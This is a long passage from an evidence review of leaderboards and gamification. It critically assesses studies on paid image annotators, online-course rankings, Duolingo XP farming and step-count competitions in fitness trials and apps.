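Film fans may tag carefully because they care about films, but paid annotators have less reason to. Researchers at the University of Southampton tested games on paid annotators twice, the second time with colleagues elsewhere.

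Feyisetan, Simperl and colleagues (2015) hired people through CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small online jobs, for the earlier study, *Improving Paid Microtasks through Gamification and Adaptive Furtherance Incentives*. Some labelled images on a plain form, and others in a game with points, levels, badges and an hourly leaderboard of the top five players. In the first experiment, people earned two cents for putting two keywords on one image. The 600 people with the plain form produced 1,200 keywords, while the 423 players produced 41,206.

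The plain form stopped after one image, while the game let people continue through all 200, so the comparison cannot show how much of this apparently enormous effect was due to the game. It does show that many people will label images without pay once they have started.

The researchers measured quality by how much the keywords overlapped with existing labels for the same images. In the first experiment, the overlap was 53% in the game and 43% on the plain form. In the second, which paid ten cents for 11 images, it was 45% in the basic game and 48% on the form. The game gave bonus points for matching the existing labels, so players had an extra reason to do it. Measuring overlap also favours obvious words, since an unusual but accurate keyword is less likely to be among the labels.

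The later experiment, *Qrowdsmith* (Maddalena, Ibáñez and colleagues, 2023), fixed the main problem. It asked 800 paid workers to count objects such as cars and bicycles in street photographs, with 100 workers in each of eight versions of the task. Depending on the version, workers had to annotate one photograph for £0.20 or 11 for £0.50, and could then continue for as long as they liked without further pay. The game versions had a scoreboard, badges, levels, bonus points and a chat window, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the scoreboard.

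Almost everybody did some unpaid work, even without the game. Workers who had to annotate one photograph did a total of 1,682 extra ones in the plain version and 1,849 in the game version. Among those who had to annotate 11, the totals were 1,023 and 1,132. The game added about 10% in both cases, far less than the earlier experiment suggested. The median worker did less in the game versions, and Maddalena and colleagues think that a handful of very keen players produced the increase. As with the Electorate badge on Stack Overflow, a small group may account for most of the effect.

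In four further versions, workers who tried to leave were offered a reward for annotating 11 more photographs. Of those offered another £0.50, 35% finished the extra work, compared with 18% of those offered points, 17% of those offered a special badge and 8% of those offered the ability to see another worker's answers.

The researchers scored each count from 0 to 1 according to how close it was to the true number. Accuracy on the unpaid extra photographs did not differ significantly across versions. But after workers accepted a reward for continuing, their counts became less accurate and they spent less time on each photograph. Accuracy fell most when the reward was money. None of the rewards depended on accuracy, so workers had little reason to be careful. They may also have been tired, because the rewarded photographs always came last. Only some workers chose to do those photographs, which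 may also have affected the results. Maddalena and colleagues nevertheless advise against such rewards when quality is critical, and suggest hiring more people instead.

More recent evidence on games for paid annotators is less encouraging about effort. In *Game On?*, Gamboa, Niayeshnia and colleagues (2026) added points and badges, but no leaderboard, to a task in which workers decided whether a box in a picture contained a car. In two studies, with 89 and 470 workers, the game elements had no significant overall effect on enjoyment, accuracy or the number of sessions people completed. The session result is weak evidence, because workers could complete at most three sessions and the median worker completed all three even without the game elements. Women were less accurate with the game elements in the larger study, but not in the smaller one.

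Gamboa and colleagues also describe two studies by other researchers in which quality clearly fell. In one, workers labelling 3D models produced more in a game version, at least at first, but were less often correct than in the plain version. In the other, people marking out objects in pictures did much worse when the researchers turned the task into a game, apparently because they concentrated on playing it.

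## Rankings of students in online courses

Students usually take an exam afterwards, unlike people who label pictures, so researchers can check whether a leaderboard that gets students to do more exercises also gets them to learn more. They can do this even if the leaderboard ranks students by something other than learning, such as the number of activities they have finished.

### Courses with and without a leaderboard

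*The Effectiveness of Gamification Tools in Enhancing Academic Performance and Motivation* describes two experiments in fully online undergraduate physics courses, one with 102 students and one with 88. Students were randomly assigned to receive badges, a leaderboard, both or neither. In the first course, badges and ranks depended on quiz scores, which made up 40% of the grade. In the second, they depended on quiz and assignment scores, which made up the whole grade. Most students liked the badges and leaderboards, but neither had a significant effect on academic performance in either course.

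Both experiments were small. If half of each class had a leaderboard, an effect had to be at least 0.55 to 0.6 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. An improvement of half a standard deviation would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 69th percentile. A smaller benefit or harm could easily have gone undetected. Everything the leaderboards counted also counted towards the grade, so students already had a good reason to do well at it.

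A leaderboard may have a larger effect when it rewards optional work. In *Exploring the Effects of Leaderboards on an Online Professional Development Course*, Lazaro and De Leon (2024) randomly assigned 91 teachers to take a five-week course with or without a leaderboard. Teachers with the leaderboard completed 137.5% more optional activities, spent 23.8% more time on the course and viewed 9.6% more of its sections. They also scored higher on the final test, averaging 24.3 out of 30 against 21.4.

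The 137.5% increase is weaker evidence than it seems. Lazaro and De Leon do not give the number of activities behind it. A rise from 8 to 19 would produce the same figure, so a few keen teachers could account for it. They report no significance tests for any of the activity measures. Teachers with the leaderboard also collected points, which may have encouraged them even without a ranking.

The test result has a p-value of 0.05, which is borderline, and the two groups may not have started level. Lazaro and De Leon report a "gain" of 0.58 for the leaderboard group and 0.46 for the other. Education researchers usually calculate this as the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

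gain = (final score − first score) / (30 − first score)

If that is what the figures mean, the leaderboard group averaged about 16.3 on the first test and the other group about 14.1. Most of the final gap of 2.8 points would have existed before the course began, and the leaderboard group would have improved by 7.9 points, compared with 7.3 for the other group. The difference on the first test was not statistically significant, but it can still distort a comparison of final scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the leaderboard raised effort than that it improved learning.

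Hanus and Fox (2015) followed 71 students in two classes through a 16-week semester. Both classes had the same curriculum, but one also had a leaderboard and badges. Over time, students in that class reported less motivation, satisfaction and empowerment than students in the other. They also scored lower on the final exam, and their lower intrinsic motivation statistically accounted for the difference in scores.

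This design supports only a weak causal claim. One whole class had the leaderboard and the other did not, so the study is closer to a comparison of two classes than of 71 independent students. An inconvenient timetable or a few disruptive students could affect everybody in one class and nobody in the other. Surveying students four times helps because it shows that the classes became more different during the semester, but something other than the leaderboard could have caused the change.

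The link between motivation and exam scores is also uncertain, because struggling in the course may itself lower students' motivation. Students received the badges and the leaderboard together, so the study cannot separate their effects. The study is a good reason to measure motivation in future trials, but it does not establish that rankings lower exam scores.

### Telling students their rank in private

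The strongest evidence that ranking can improve learning comes from a trial in which students saw only their own rank. Dobrescu, Faravelli and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Incentives and Social Learning*, studied more than 1,000 students on an introductory microeconomics course at a selective university. The students worked through an online assignment that lasted all semester. The software ranked them by the product of two rates:

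score = (exercises completed / exercises available) × (successful attempts / all attempts)

The second rate, completed exercises divided by attempts, lowers the scores of students who guess. On an assignment with 100 exercises, a student who completes 80 in 100 attempts scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while a student who completes all 100 by guessing, and needs 250 attempts, scores 1 × 0.4 = 0.40.

The researchers randomly divided the students into a control group, which never saw a rank, and four groups that did. In the main version, a student's rank appeared on their screen for one minute each time it changed. The rank did not affect anyone's grade. Completing the exercises counted for 20% of the grade for every student in the trial.

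Students with the main version finished an average of 62 places higher than the control group, out of 1,093. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the course's supervised exams, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. Since the exams did not count towards the rank, this is good evidence of real learning. The students' grades in other courses did not fall that semester, and in the next semester their grades were 0.17 standard deviations higher.

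Students who saw their rank spent no more time on the assignment. But among students who used the course's discussion boards, those who saw their rank posted about 53% more often. Dobrescu and colleagues think that seeing their rank leads students to ask whether they are studying in the best way, and that they then learn from each other. This is plausible, though the researchers did not randomise who used the boards. Students in the control group could read the same posts and may have benefited too, in which case the trial underestimates the effect.

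Of the other three versions, one showed the rank all the time, one only after a rise, and one only after a fall. All four versions had positive estimated effects on exam marks, but only the main one differed significantly from the control group. The main version, in which the rank disappeared after a minute, did not differ significantly from the one that kept it on the screen, so the trial does not establish that a disappearing rank works better. The result depends heavily on one version out of four, which weakens the case for private ranking. The trial later appeared in a journal as *Relative Performance Feedback in Education* (2021).

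*The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Social Comparison on MOOC Participation* (Li and Zhang, 2016) reports a randomised experiment on one of China's largest platforms for massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join. Students who received a private comparison participated significantly less than the control group, and also less than students who received a public comparison. Small cash payments made no significant difference. The experiment therefore favours public over private comparison, but this difference doesn't show that public comparison raises participation, because private comparison seems to have lowered it.

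The two studies may conflict because MOOC students can leave whenever they like. A disappointing rank might lead them to give up, while a microeconomics student still has to finish an assignment for the grade. The studies also measured different things, and students can participate less without learning less.

A rank tells students little if they already know roughly where they stand, so its effect may also depend on their prior beliefs. *Does Relative Performance Feedback Improve Academic Outcomes?* reports a preregistered trial with 386 undergraduates at a Spanish university. Feedback on relative performance improved results among students whose expectations had not matched their actual performance.

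### Putting names on the board

A public leaderboard also shows a student's performance to classmates, which some students don't want. In *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?*, Bursztyn and Jensen (2015) studied a change to learning software that American high schools used mainly for remedial English and maths. Students answered multiple-choice questions and learned privately whether they were right. In September 2011, a month into the school year, the software company added points and leaderboards without warning. Anyone in a class could now see the names of its top three scorers, and each student could look up their own rank.

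The company meant the leaderboard to motivate students, but their performance fell by 24%, and by 40% among those who had previously been in the top quarter of their class. They mostly attempted fewer questions and did not get a larger share wrong. They also used the software less outside school. Students at the bottom improved slightly. Bursztyn and Jensen conclude that some students were willing to work hard only if their classmates did not find out.

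The company changed the software for everyone at once, so this is only a before-and-after comparison, although it covers more than 5,000 students. Regression to the mean would by itself make the top students fall back and the bottom ones improve, but it cannot explain a large fall in the average of all students. Something else that happened in September could explain that fall, and so could students' dislike of the points.

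Bursztyn and Jensen's second study tests the effect of publicity much more directly, though it involves no leaderboard. They offered students at four low-income high schools in Los Angeles a free online course to prepare for the SAT, a college entrance exam. They randomly gave each student one of two sign-up forms, which differed by one word. On one form, the student's decision would be kept private from everyone "including" the other students in the room, and on the other, from everyone "except" them.

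In ordinary classes, sign-ups were 11 percentage points lower when classmates would find out who had signed up. In honours classes, which are more advanced, it made no difference. The most informative comparison is among students who took some classes of each kind, because the researchers' timetable determined which classmates they were with when they received the offer. Among these students, publicity lowered sign-ups by 15 points in ordinary classes and raised them by 8 points in honours classes.

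Concern about what peers think may explain why public leaderboards have such different effects. Lazaro and De Leon's leaderboard also showed names, but only those of the top ten, and the teachers taking the training course did more. Teachers probably don't lose friends by finishing an optional activity. Bursztyn and Jensen acknowledge that remedial students may be unusually worried about what their classmates think, so the 24% decline in their study should not be applied to students in general.

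Showing students' names on a leaderboard can also be useful. Bai, Hew and colleagues (2021), in *From top to bottom*, asked postgraduates on two online courses with leaderboards whether they would rather be anonymous. On the first course, 15 of the 24 preferred to show names, and on the second, 14 of 26 did. Some said that names showed them whom to ask for help. But on the first course, most of the students at the bottom of the leaderboard would have felt more comfortable with their names hidden.

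### Students at the top, in the middle and at the bottom

Bai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a student's position on a leaderboard affects motivation and learning. One of their courses had an absolute leaderboard, which listed every student, and the other had a relative leaderboard, which showed each student only a few others ranked nearby. Students earned points for taking part in online activities, but the points did not count towards the grade. At the end, the researchers split each class into thirds by points.

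| | Top third | Middle third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Absolute leaderboard** | | | |
| Final grade (out of 100) | 83 | 84 | 83 |
| Intrinsic motivation (1 to 7), start and end | 5.2, 5.7 | 4.7, 5.3 | 4.7, 4.7 |
| **Relative leaderboard** | | | |
| Final grade (out of 100) | 91 | 76 | 69 |
| Intrinsic motivation (1 to 7), start and end | 4.3, 4.5 | 4.6, 4.9 | 4.9, 4.8 |

With the absolute leaderboard, the top third ended up significantly more motivated than the bottom third. But the bottom third were as motivated at the end as at the start, so there is no sign that the leaderboard discouraged them. With the relative leaderboard, the top third got much better grades.

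Neither result shows that leaderboard position had an effect. Students earned their positions over the semester rather than being assigned them at random, and keen students tend to collect more points and get better grades with or without a leaderboard. On the relative leaderboard, the students who finished in the top third had averaged 18 on a test at the start of the course, compared with 10 for the bottom third. Each third contained only eight to ten people. The two courses had different subjects and teachers, so comparing them cannot show which kind of leaderboard is better.

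To measure the effect of rank, researchers need some students to rank higher than others for reasons unrelated to ability or enthusiasm. In *Rank Response Functions in an Online Learning Environment*, Klausmann, Wagner and Zipperle (2021) did this on a German exam-preparation website. The site put its active users into groups of up to ten people with similar past results, then added 1,009 less active users to these groups at random. The same person could therefore rank eighth in a strong group or second in a weak one. Users were anonymous and could not chat, so they had no reputation to protect.

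The researchers looked at whether people kept using the site after seeing their rank. On the busiest day of the month, each step down the ranking made people about nine percentage points less likely to continue. A U-shaped curve also fitted the data, with people near fifth place the most likely to stop. When the researchers used an earlier day as the cutoff, neither pattern was statistically significant. There was no clear relationship overall between rank and the number of exercises people later solved correctly. In the lower half of the rankings, people with worse ranks solved fewer exercises correctly, but this result was significant only at the 10% level and only with the earlier cutoff.

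Other studies disagree about who benefits. Dobrescu and colleagues found similar gains for weak and strong students. Klausmann and colleagues cite a study of primary school children by Hermes and colleagues (2021), in which feedback on relative performance helped low achievers and made no difference to high achievers. Together with the high school results, these findings give little support to the common worry that rankings mainly hurt students at the bottom. The clearest harm was to the best remedial students, who had the most to fear from having their names displayed. The U-shaped curve suggests that rankings may work less well for people in the middle, but one cutoff day on one website is weak evidence.

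A student's rank may also matter less than what they want from the course. Leung, Santhanam and colleagues (2023), in *Could Gamification Designs Enhance Online Learning through Personalization?*, followed 760 college students on a MOOC platform for five weeks and gave some of them positively worded feedback on their performance. Students who mainly wanted to avoid doing badly became more engaged and learned more with this feedback, while those who mainly wanted to master the subject did worse with it. Because the feedback did not compare students with one another, the experiment does not show how either group would react to a leaderboard.

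### Collecting points on Duolingo

In the microeconomics trial, a student could not climb far without solving new exercises correctly. Leaderboards in language apps can be much easier to exploit. Duolingo awards experience points (XP) for finishing lessons. Each week it randomly puts users into groups of 30, ranks them by XP, and moves them up or down between leagues based on where they finish. The top league is Diamond.

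Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022), in *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, analysed 357 posts and 30,618 comments written on Duolingo's forums between 2012 and 2021. They also interviewed 15 people who had misused the app's game features, many of whom had collected XP without learning much.

The simplest method is to repeat easy lessons, which users call XP farming. One user complained that people could keep practising the first skill and always get the same XP. Another said that repeating stories was one of the easiest ways to climb the leagues. If a familiar lesson takes two minutes, a new one takes ten, and both earn the same XP, a farmer can finish thirty lessons in an hour and a serious learner six. The farmer then gets five times as many points while learning almost nothing.

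Other users broke the rules. One interviewee paid for a hacking tool after Duolingo changed its XP policy and did not answer their emails. Another cheated to climb the leaderboards while learning Chinese, and found that most of their answers were wrong after they stopped cheating. Some people did not cheat but rushed through many lessons without trying to remember anything. One interviewee, who farmed XP for many nights, recalled "literally seeing real learning as an obstacle to my success".

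The most common reason people gave was competitiveness, but the design of the leagues added to the pressure. One user dropped out of the Diamond league after earning 800 XP in a week, although Duolingo's settings described 50 XP a day, or 350 a week, as an "extreme" goal. Another was convinced that everyone else on the leaderboard was cheating and decided to cheat "just once" to avoid relegation. If enough people think like this, honest learners fall down the rankings and have more reason to cheat too.

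The study shows how misuse happens but not how common it is. The researchers searched the forums for words such as "cheat", "misuse" and "harmful", and even then only about 21% of the forum material they collected concerned misuse. They interviewed only people who had misused the app. They did not test anyone's language skills, so the evidence that people learned less comes from users' own accounts.

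Users suggested awarding less XP for old lessons and more for difficult ones, which would remove much of the reward for farming. They also wanted to be able to switch the leagues off. Neither change would stop someone with a hacking tool, and Hadi Mogavi and colleagues recommend a better way for users to report cheats.

### Meta-analyses of gamified learning

A meta-analysis averages the effects found in many studies, which researchers in this field usually express in standard deviations. Several recent meta-analyses report that gamification helps students by large amounts, though these estimates may be wrong.

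| Meta-analysis | Behaviour | Motivation or attitudes | Learning or achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailer and Homner (2020) | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Dai and colleagues (2025) | – | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* | – | 0.65 | – |
| Treve (2026) | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |

*Gamification in Asynchronous Online Learning* (Treve, 2026), the newest review, combines 28 studies with a total of 5,230 learners in courses that students take on their own schedule. Treve excluded articles that reported statistically non-significant results, so the review's averages are close to worthless as estimates of how much gamification helps.

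Suppose gamification really improves exam scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and many researchers test it with 50 students in each group. The standard error would be about 0.2, so only estimates above roughly 0.39 would be statistically significant. About one trial in six would produce such an estimate, and the average among those trials would be about 0.5, which is more than twice the true effect and close to Treve's figures. A rule that includes only significant results leaves out studies like the two physics experiments, which found nothing significant. Treve also found signs of publication bias and reports that the results survived further checks, but reanalyzing the included studies can't recover the results of the excluded ones.

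The older meta-analysis by Sailer and Homner, which Bai and colleagues cite, is the only one in the table with a separate figure for behaviour. That figure is based on nine studies and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.46, so the true effect could be tiny or substantial. The effect on learning remained when Sailer and Homner restricted the analysis to more rigorous studies, but the effects on motivation and behaviour were less stable.

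Averages also hide a lot of variation. In *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education*, about 89% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. A teacher who introduces a leaderboard therefore can't count on getting the average effect.

Dai and colleagues looked for an explanation in how designers combine game elements. According to *Von Wettkämpfen zu Rollenspielen* (2025), a German summary of their work by Clearing House Unterricht, the average effect was 0.04 when a course added only rules and goals, and the confidence interval included zero. The effect was 0.49 when the course also had challenges, and adding a fantasy element as well made almost no further difference (0.50). Treve, by contrast, found that stories worked much better than points, badges or leaderboards, and that schoolchildren benefited more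 than university students. Sailer and Homner also found that fiction and social interaction helped explain why results differed.

These comparisons are between studies, and nobody randomised which courses got a story or a challenge. Teachers who write a story for their course may also write better exercises. Most of the courses also combined several game elements, so even an accurate average would not isolate the effect of a leaderboard. The individual experiments are more useful for estimating that effect, and in the best of them, students got better exam results when they saw their rank in private.

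## Step-count leaderboards in fitness apps

People who climb a step leaderboard have usually walked further, whereas Duolingo users can climb theirs by repeating lessons they already know. Quality is harder to define than effort here, since one step is about as good as another. It depends on whether the extra walking improves people's health, whether they keep it up, whether anyone gets hurt, and whether the recorded steps were really taken. Researchers have measured step counts much more thoroughly than any of these.

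### The STEP UP trial

STEP UP is a randomised trial of 602 overweight and obese American adults, described in *Effectiveness of Behaviorally Designed Gamification Interventions With Social Incentives* (2019). All participants worked for the consulting firm Deloitte, according to *Association between behavioral phenotypes and response to a physical activity intervention* (Chen, Changolkar and colleagues, 2020). They wore wrist trackers and averaged about 6,200 steps a day before the trial.

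Participants chose a goal for increasing their steps, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups of about 150. The control group got only feedback from the tracker. The other three groups played a 24-week game in which they earned points and moved up levels by meeting their step goals, with a different social element for each group. The researchers switched the game off after that and tracked everyone for another 12 weeks.

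| Group | Social element | Extra steps a day during the game | Extra steps a day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | A friend or relative received weekly progress reports | 689 (267 to 977) | 428 (19 to 837) |
| Collaboration | Teams of three, with one member's steps representing the team each day | 637 (258 to 1,017) | 126 (−248 to 468) |
| Competition | Groups of three, with a leaderboard emailed every week | 920 (513 to 1,328) | 569 (142 to 996) |

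*Differences from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.*

The competition group walked 920 extra steps a day, which is just under half a mile, or about 15% of what participants walked before the trial. This is good evidence that a game with a leaderboard can get people to walk more for six months.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the leaderboard itself. All three game groups had points and levels, and no group had those alone, so we cannot tell from the trial how much the ranking added. The competition group walked 231 more steps a day than the support group and 283 more than the collaboration group, but these gaps could easily be due to chance. The groups were all about the same size, so the margin of error on these gaps should be similar to the margin against the control group, which was about 400 steps either way.

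After the game ended, the competition and support groups both kept about 62% of their gains, while the collaboration group kept only about 20%. The trial therefore doesn't show that a ranking creates more lasting habits than a supportive relative does. Penn Medicine, the health system whose researchers worked on the trial, announced that only the competition group had sustained its higher activity, which is true if "sustained" means "remained significantly above the control group". The support group's p-value was 0.04, but the researchers required one below 0.017 instead of the usual 0.05 because they were comparing three groups with the control.

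Chen and colleagues later sorted the participants into three types, based on their personality, habits and background. Just over half were relatively outgoing and motivated. Only competition had a significant effect on this group, raising steps by 945 a day. After the game ended, the difference fell to 266 and was no longer significant. A fifth of participants were less active and less sociable. All three games raised this group's steps by 1,100 to 1,200 a day, and most of the increase lasted after the games ended. No game had a significant effect on the remaining quarter, who tended to be less conscientious and to sleep badly.

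The less sociable participants gained as much from a supportive relative as from a leaderboard, so they may not have needed rivals. However, each group included only about 30 of them, and the researchers defined the three types after the trial.

### Trials with smaller effects

A pilot trial in South Carolina came closer to isolating the game elements. *Harnessing technology and gamification to increase adult physical activity* (2023) describes a 12-week walking programme for 116 people in 24 teams of friends, relatives or co-workers. Every team got Fitbit trackers, step goals and weekly advice. The researchers randomly chose some teams to also compete on a leaderboard and play a second game in which they lost points for missing weekly challenges.

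The competing teams averaged 7,988 Fitbit steps a day during the programme, compared with 7,041 for the others. The gap was about as large as in STEP UP, but it was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the teams. With only 24 teams, the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile effect.

*Effectiveness of gamified team competition as mHealth intervention for medical interns* reports a far larger experiment, with 1,779 newly qualified American doctors. The researchers switched team competitions on and off at random and found that the doctors walked 106 more steps a day when they were competing. The effect appeared to shrink by about 15 steps each week, but this decline was not statistically significant. Junior doctors may have too little free time to walk much more, even if they want their team to win.

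*Digital-based physical activity interventions implemented across the League of Arab States* summarises a walking contest between university campuses in Qatar that did not significantly increase steps among 397 staff and students. Participants uploaded their step counts more often during the first phase, when they received reminders. An app company that measured success by uploads could therefore have mistaken more frequent reporting for more walking.

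### Fitbit leaderboards among friends

The researchers in these trials decided who competed and usually against whom, whereas people on a commercial app choose for themselves. Hydari, Adjerid and Striegel (2022), in *Health Wearables, Gamification, and Healthful Activity*, studied 516 undergraduates at an American university who wore Fitbits between 2015 and 2017. Two Fitbit users who agree to share their data appear on each other's leaderboards, which rank people by steps over the past seven days. About half of the students joined a leaderboard.

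Students who join a leaderboard may be keener on exercise than those who don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes. Suppose joiners go from 10,000 steps a day to 10,500, while over the same weeks other students go from 10,000 to 10,130. The estimated effect is then 500 − 130 = 370 steps. The full model also allows each student to have their own trend:

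steps = student's usual level + effect of that week + student's own trend + β × (1 if on a leaderboard, 0 if not) + error

Hydari and colleagues estimated that the leaderboard raised daily steps by 370, or 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35 to 705 steps.

This method removes the influence of a student's fixed traits, such as a love of running, and of events that affect all students at once, such as exam week. It cannot remove the influence of a change in one student's life at the time they join. A student who resolves to get fit in January might start walking more and accept a friend's invitation in the same week. The estimated effect of the leaderboard would then include the walking that came from the resolution.

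The researchers checked for this in several ways:

- **A false starting date.** They tested for an effect in the month before students actually joined and found a difference of −4 steps. Joiners therefore don't seem to have been walking more already. But the margin of error was about 500 steps either way, so the test could have missed an increase as large as the leaderboard's supposed effect.
- **Who sent the invitations.** A student who sets up a leaderboard is more likely to have just decided to exercise. The researchers could not see who had invited whom, but they identified probable inviters from the size of the leaderboard and how long its other members had used Fitbit. The effect was not significantly different for these students, though this estimate was also imprecise.
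- **Similar students.** When they used survey answers to make the joiners and non-joiners more alike, the estimate barely changed, at 343 steps.
- **Empty leaderboards.** Some students joined leaderboards on which nobody else was active, and these had no significant effect on steps. This is the most persuasive check, because a newly motivated student should walk more even if their friends have stopped wearing their Fitbits.

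Together, these checks make it reasonably likely that the leaderboards raised step counts a little on average, but they don't replace a randomised trial, as Hydari and colleagues acknowledge.

The average also combines gains and losses:

| Activity before joining | Change in steps a day |
|---|---|
| Least active quarter of students (about 8,000 steps a day) | +1,365 |
| Middle half | +859 |
| Most active quarter (about 13,000 steps a day) | −631 |

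Many researchers had expected leaderboards to help active people more, because they are more likely to win. Hydari and colleagues suggest that people also use a leaderboard to judge how much exercise is normal. An inactive student will probably see friends who walk more, while a very active student will mostly see friends who walk less, and may relax. Similarly, the high school students who responded worst to a public leaderboard had previously been doing best.

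Regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern, because the researchers sorted students by how active they were before joining. Comparing them with other students removes this problem only if those students were equally likely to be in an unusually active or inactive period.

The least active quarter also walked more than the average STEP UP participant did even with the leaderboard, so most people would not call them sedentary, although Hydari and colleagues do.

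### Board size and rank

The leaderboards were small, with an average of 2.3 active members besides the student. Each additional active member was associated with about 165 more steps a day, and the benefit peaked at around eight members. The least active students gained even on small boards where they did not come first, and they gained most on boards of about five. The most active students did worst on small boards. Unless they were in first place, the leaderboard reduced their steps until they had about six active rivals.

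This fits the idea that very active people need serious competition, since on a board with one or two friends they can walk less than usual and still win. But students chose their own friends, and those with many active friends probably differ from those with few. On MovieLens, where Leung assigned people to groups at random, group size alone made no difference.

Students who ranked first one week walked 578 more steps a day the next week. Winning may have encouraged them, or they may have been in an active spell that lasted longer than a week. A student who has just started training for a race, for example, is likely to come first this week and walk a lot next week too. The random tie-breaks on MovieLens are better evidence that rank matters, though they concern rating films rather than walking.

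### Walking contests in the Argus app

Shameli, Althoff and colleagues, in *How Gamification Affects Physical Activity*, report a much larger increase on Argus, a smartphone app that lets users challenge each other to walking contests. They analysed 2,432 seven-day contests with at least three participants, held in 2015 and early 2016. The 3,637 users averaged 6,164 steps a day outside contests and about 1,400 (23%) more during them.

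That is nearly four times the Fitbit estimate. One reason may be that the contest lasted only a week, while a Fitbit leaderboard never ends. People may be willing to walk to work for a week to beat their friends, but not all year.

The researchers compared users with themselves at other times and had no control group, so some of the increase could have happened without the contests. For example, people may prefer to start a contest in a week when they have time to walk. Users who accepted someone else's invitation increased their steps by about as much as those who started contests, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they could have declined if the week was inconvenient.

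The app also counted steps with the phone's motion sensor, so it missed steps users took without their phones. Users could raise their scores without walking more by carrying their phones on short trips, such as to the kitchen. If people carry their phones more during contests, part of the 23% increase comes from steps they were already taking.

Winners walked 25% more than in the week before the contest, second-placed users walked 13% more, and those who came last walked 4% less. How much people walked also determined where they finished, so these figures can't show that losing discouraged them. Someone who caught flu during the contest, for example, would walk less and come last. For each additional participant, the winner's increase was about 420 steps a day larger. Some of this is arithmetic, since the highest of seven scores will usually beat the highest of three even if nobody tries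 harder.

Shameli and colleagues advise app designers to match people with similar activity levels. The ranking changed about four times during the week in close contests and about 2.5 times in the most uneven ones. When participants had very different activity levels beforehand, the final gap between first and last was smaller than their usual habits would predict. The researchers take this as a sign that the contest had less effect. But the gap would also shrink if the less active participants walked more to catch up, which designers should surely welcome.

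As on Fitbit, the least active people gained most. During contests, users who normally took between 1,000 and 3,000 steps a day roughly doubled their step counts, while those who normally took over 10,000 increased theirs by 9%. Regression to the mean could exaggerate this difference too. But even the most active users walked more, so the losses among very active Fitbit users may not occur on all step leaderboards.

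### Named and anonymous rankings

Lee, Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether showing names makes a step ranking more effective (*The Effect of Social Norm-based Intervention with Observable Behaviour on Physical Activity*, 2020). They gave pedometers to 311 teenagers in Singapore, put them into groups of 12, and texted each group a ranking of its members' steps every week for 16 weeks. Half of the groups saw everyone's full name, and the other half saw only the step counts.

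Names did not significantly affect steps in any week, nor did they affect quality of life, symptoms of depression or enjoyment of exercise significantly. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect on steps. In the final week, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 1,060 fewer steps a day with names to 830 more.

Publicity had a much clearer effect on the students Bursztyn and Jensen studied, but those students had classmates watching them, while most of the teenagers in Singapore knew no one in their group. Of the teenagers in Singapore who ranked low, about half said it was no big deal, about a third said they did not care, and a fifth felt bad.

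Every teenager received a ranking, so the trial cannot show whether rankings raise effort. Both halves walked less during the trial than before it, with the average falling from about 8,400 steps a day to 7,300 in the first week. The rankings did not necessarily discourage them, since they may have walked more than usual when their pedometers were new.

### Lasting habits

Few of these researchers kept measuring activity after removing a leaderboard. In STEP UP, the competition group was still ahead of the control group 12 weeks after the competition ended, but by a smaller margin. In the South Carolina trial, the competing teams were not significantly more active than the others a year after the start. The Fitbit students' changes lasted at least ten weeks, but with their leaderboards still in place.

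*Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity* reports a trial in which American veterans played a game with points, levels and a supportive friend or relative, but no ranking. Steps rose significantly only when the researchers added money, and the increase did not last after the game ended. Comparing this trial with STEP UP gives only weak evidence that competition creates stronger habits than payment does, because the veterans were on average 17 years older than the Deloitte employees and there were only 60 veterans in each group.

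### Health and injuries

Patel, Small and colleagues (2021) did measure health in *Effect of Behaviorally Designed Gamification With Social Incentives on Lifestyle Modification*, a year-long trial of 361 overweight and obese adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. The four groups resembled those in STEP UP, but participants also tried to lose weight and lower their blood sugar.

The leaderboard in this trial, sent in a weekly email, ranked groups of three by total points rather than directly by steps. Participants received 70 points each Monday and lost 10 for every day they failed to weigh themselves, so someone could top the ranking by weighing themselves daily, however little they walked. The email also showed each person's level in the game, which did depend on their steps and weight.

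The competition group nevertheless walked 606 more steps a day than the control group over the year, and the support group walked 503 more. The competition group's steps fell only slightly in the second half of the year, while the support group's fell significantly. These figures are less certain because about 40% of the control group's step data were missing, a higher share than in any other group, and the researchers replaced the missing data with statistical estimates.

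The extra walking did not produce a significant improvement in health:

| Measure | Competition group compared with control after a year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1.1 kg | −3.5 to +1.3 |
| HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar | −0.32 percentage points | −0.91 to +0.27 |
| LDL ("bad") cholesterol | −3.9 mg/dL | −18.1 to +10.4 |

All three estimates favour the competition group, but the intervals are wide. Patel and colleagues designed the trial to detect a weight change of about 2.7 kg and an HbA1c change of 0.8 points, and both intervals include benefits of that size. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the leaderboard improved health. Every group, including the control, lost weight and lowered its blood sugar, perhaps because being in the trial led people to take their medication more regularly.

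Walking can also improve health in ways that these measures miss. Patel and colleagues cite studies in which people who walked more had lower death rates, up to about 7,500 steps a day. Those studies do not prove that walking caused the difference, since illness also makes people walk less. If it did, the gains in STEP UP and the diabetes trial matter more for health than those on Fitbit, because most participants in the two trials started below 7,500 steps, while even the least active quarter of Fitbit students averaged about 8,000. Hydari and colleagues argue that leaderboards probably made students healthier on average, but they did not observe health outcomes.

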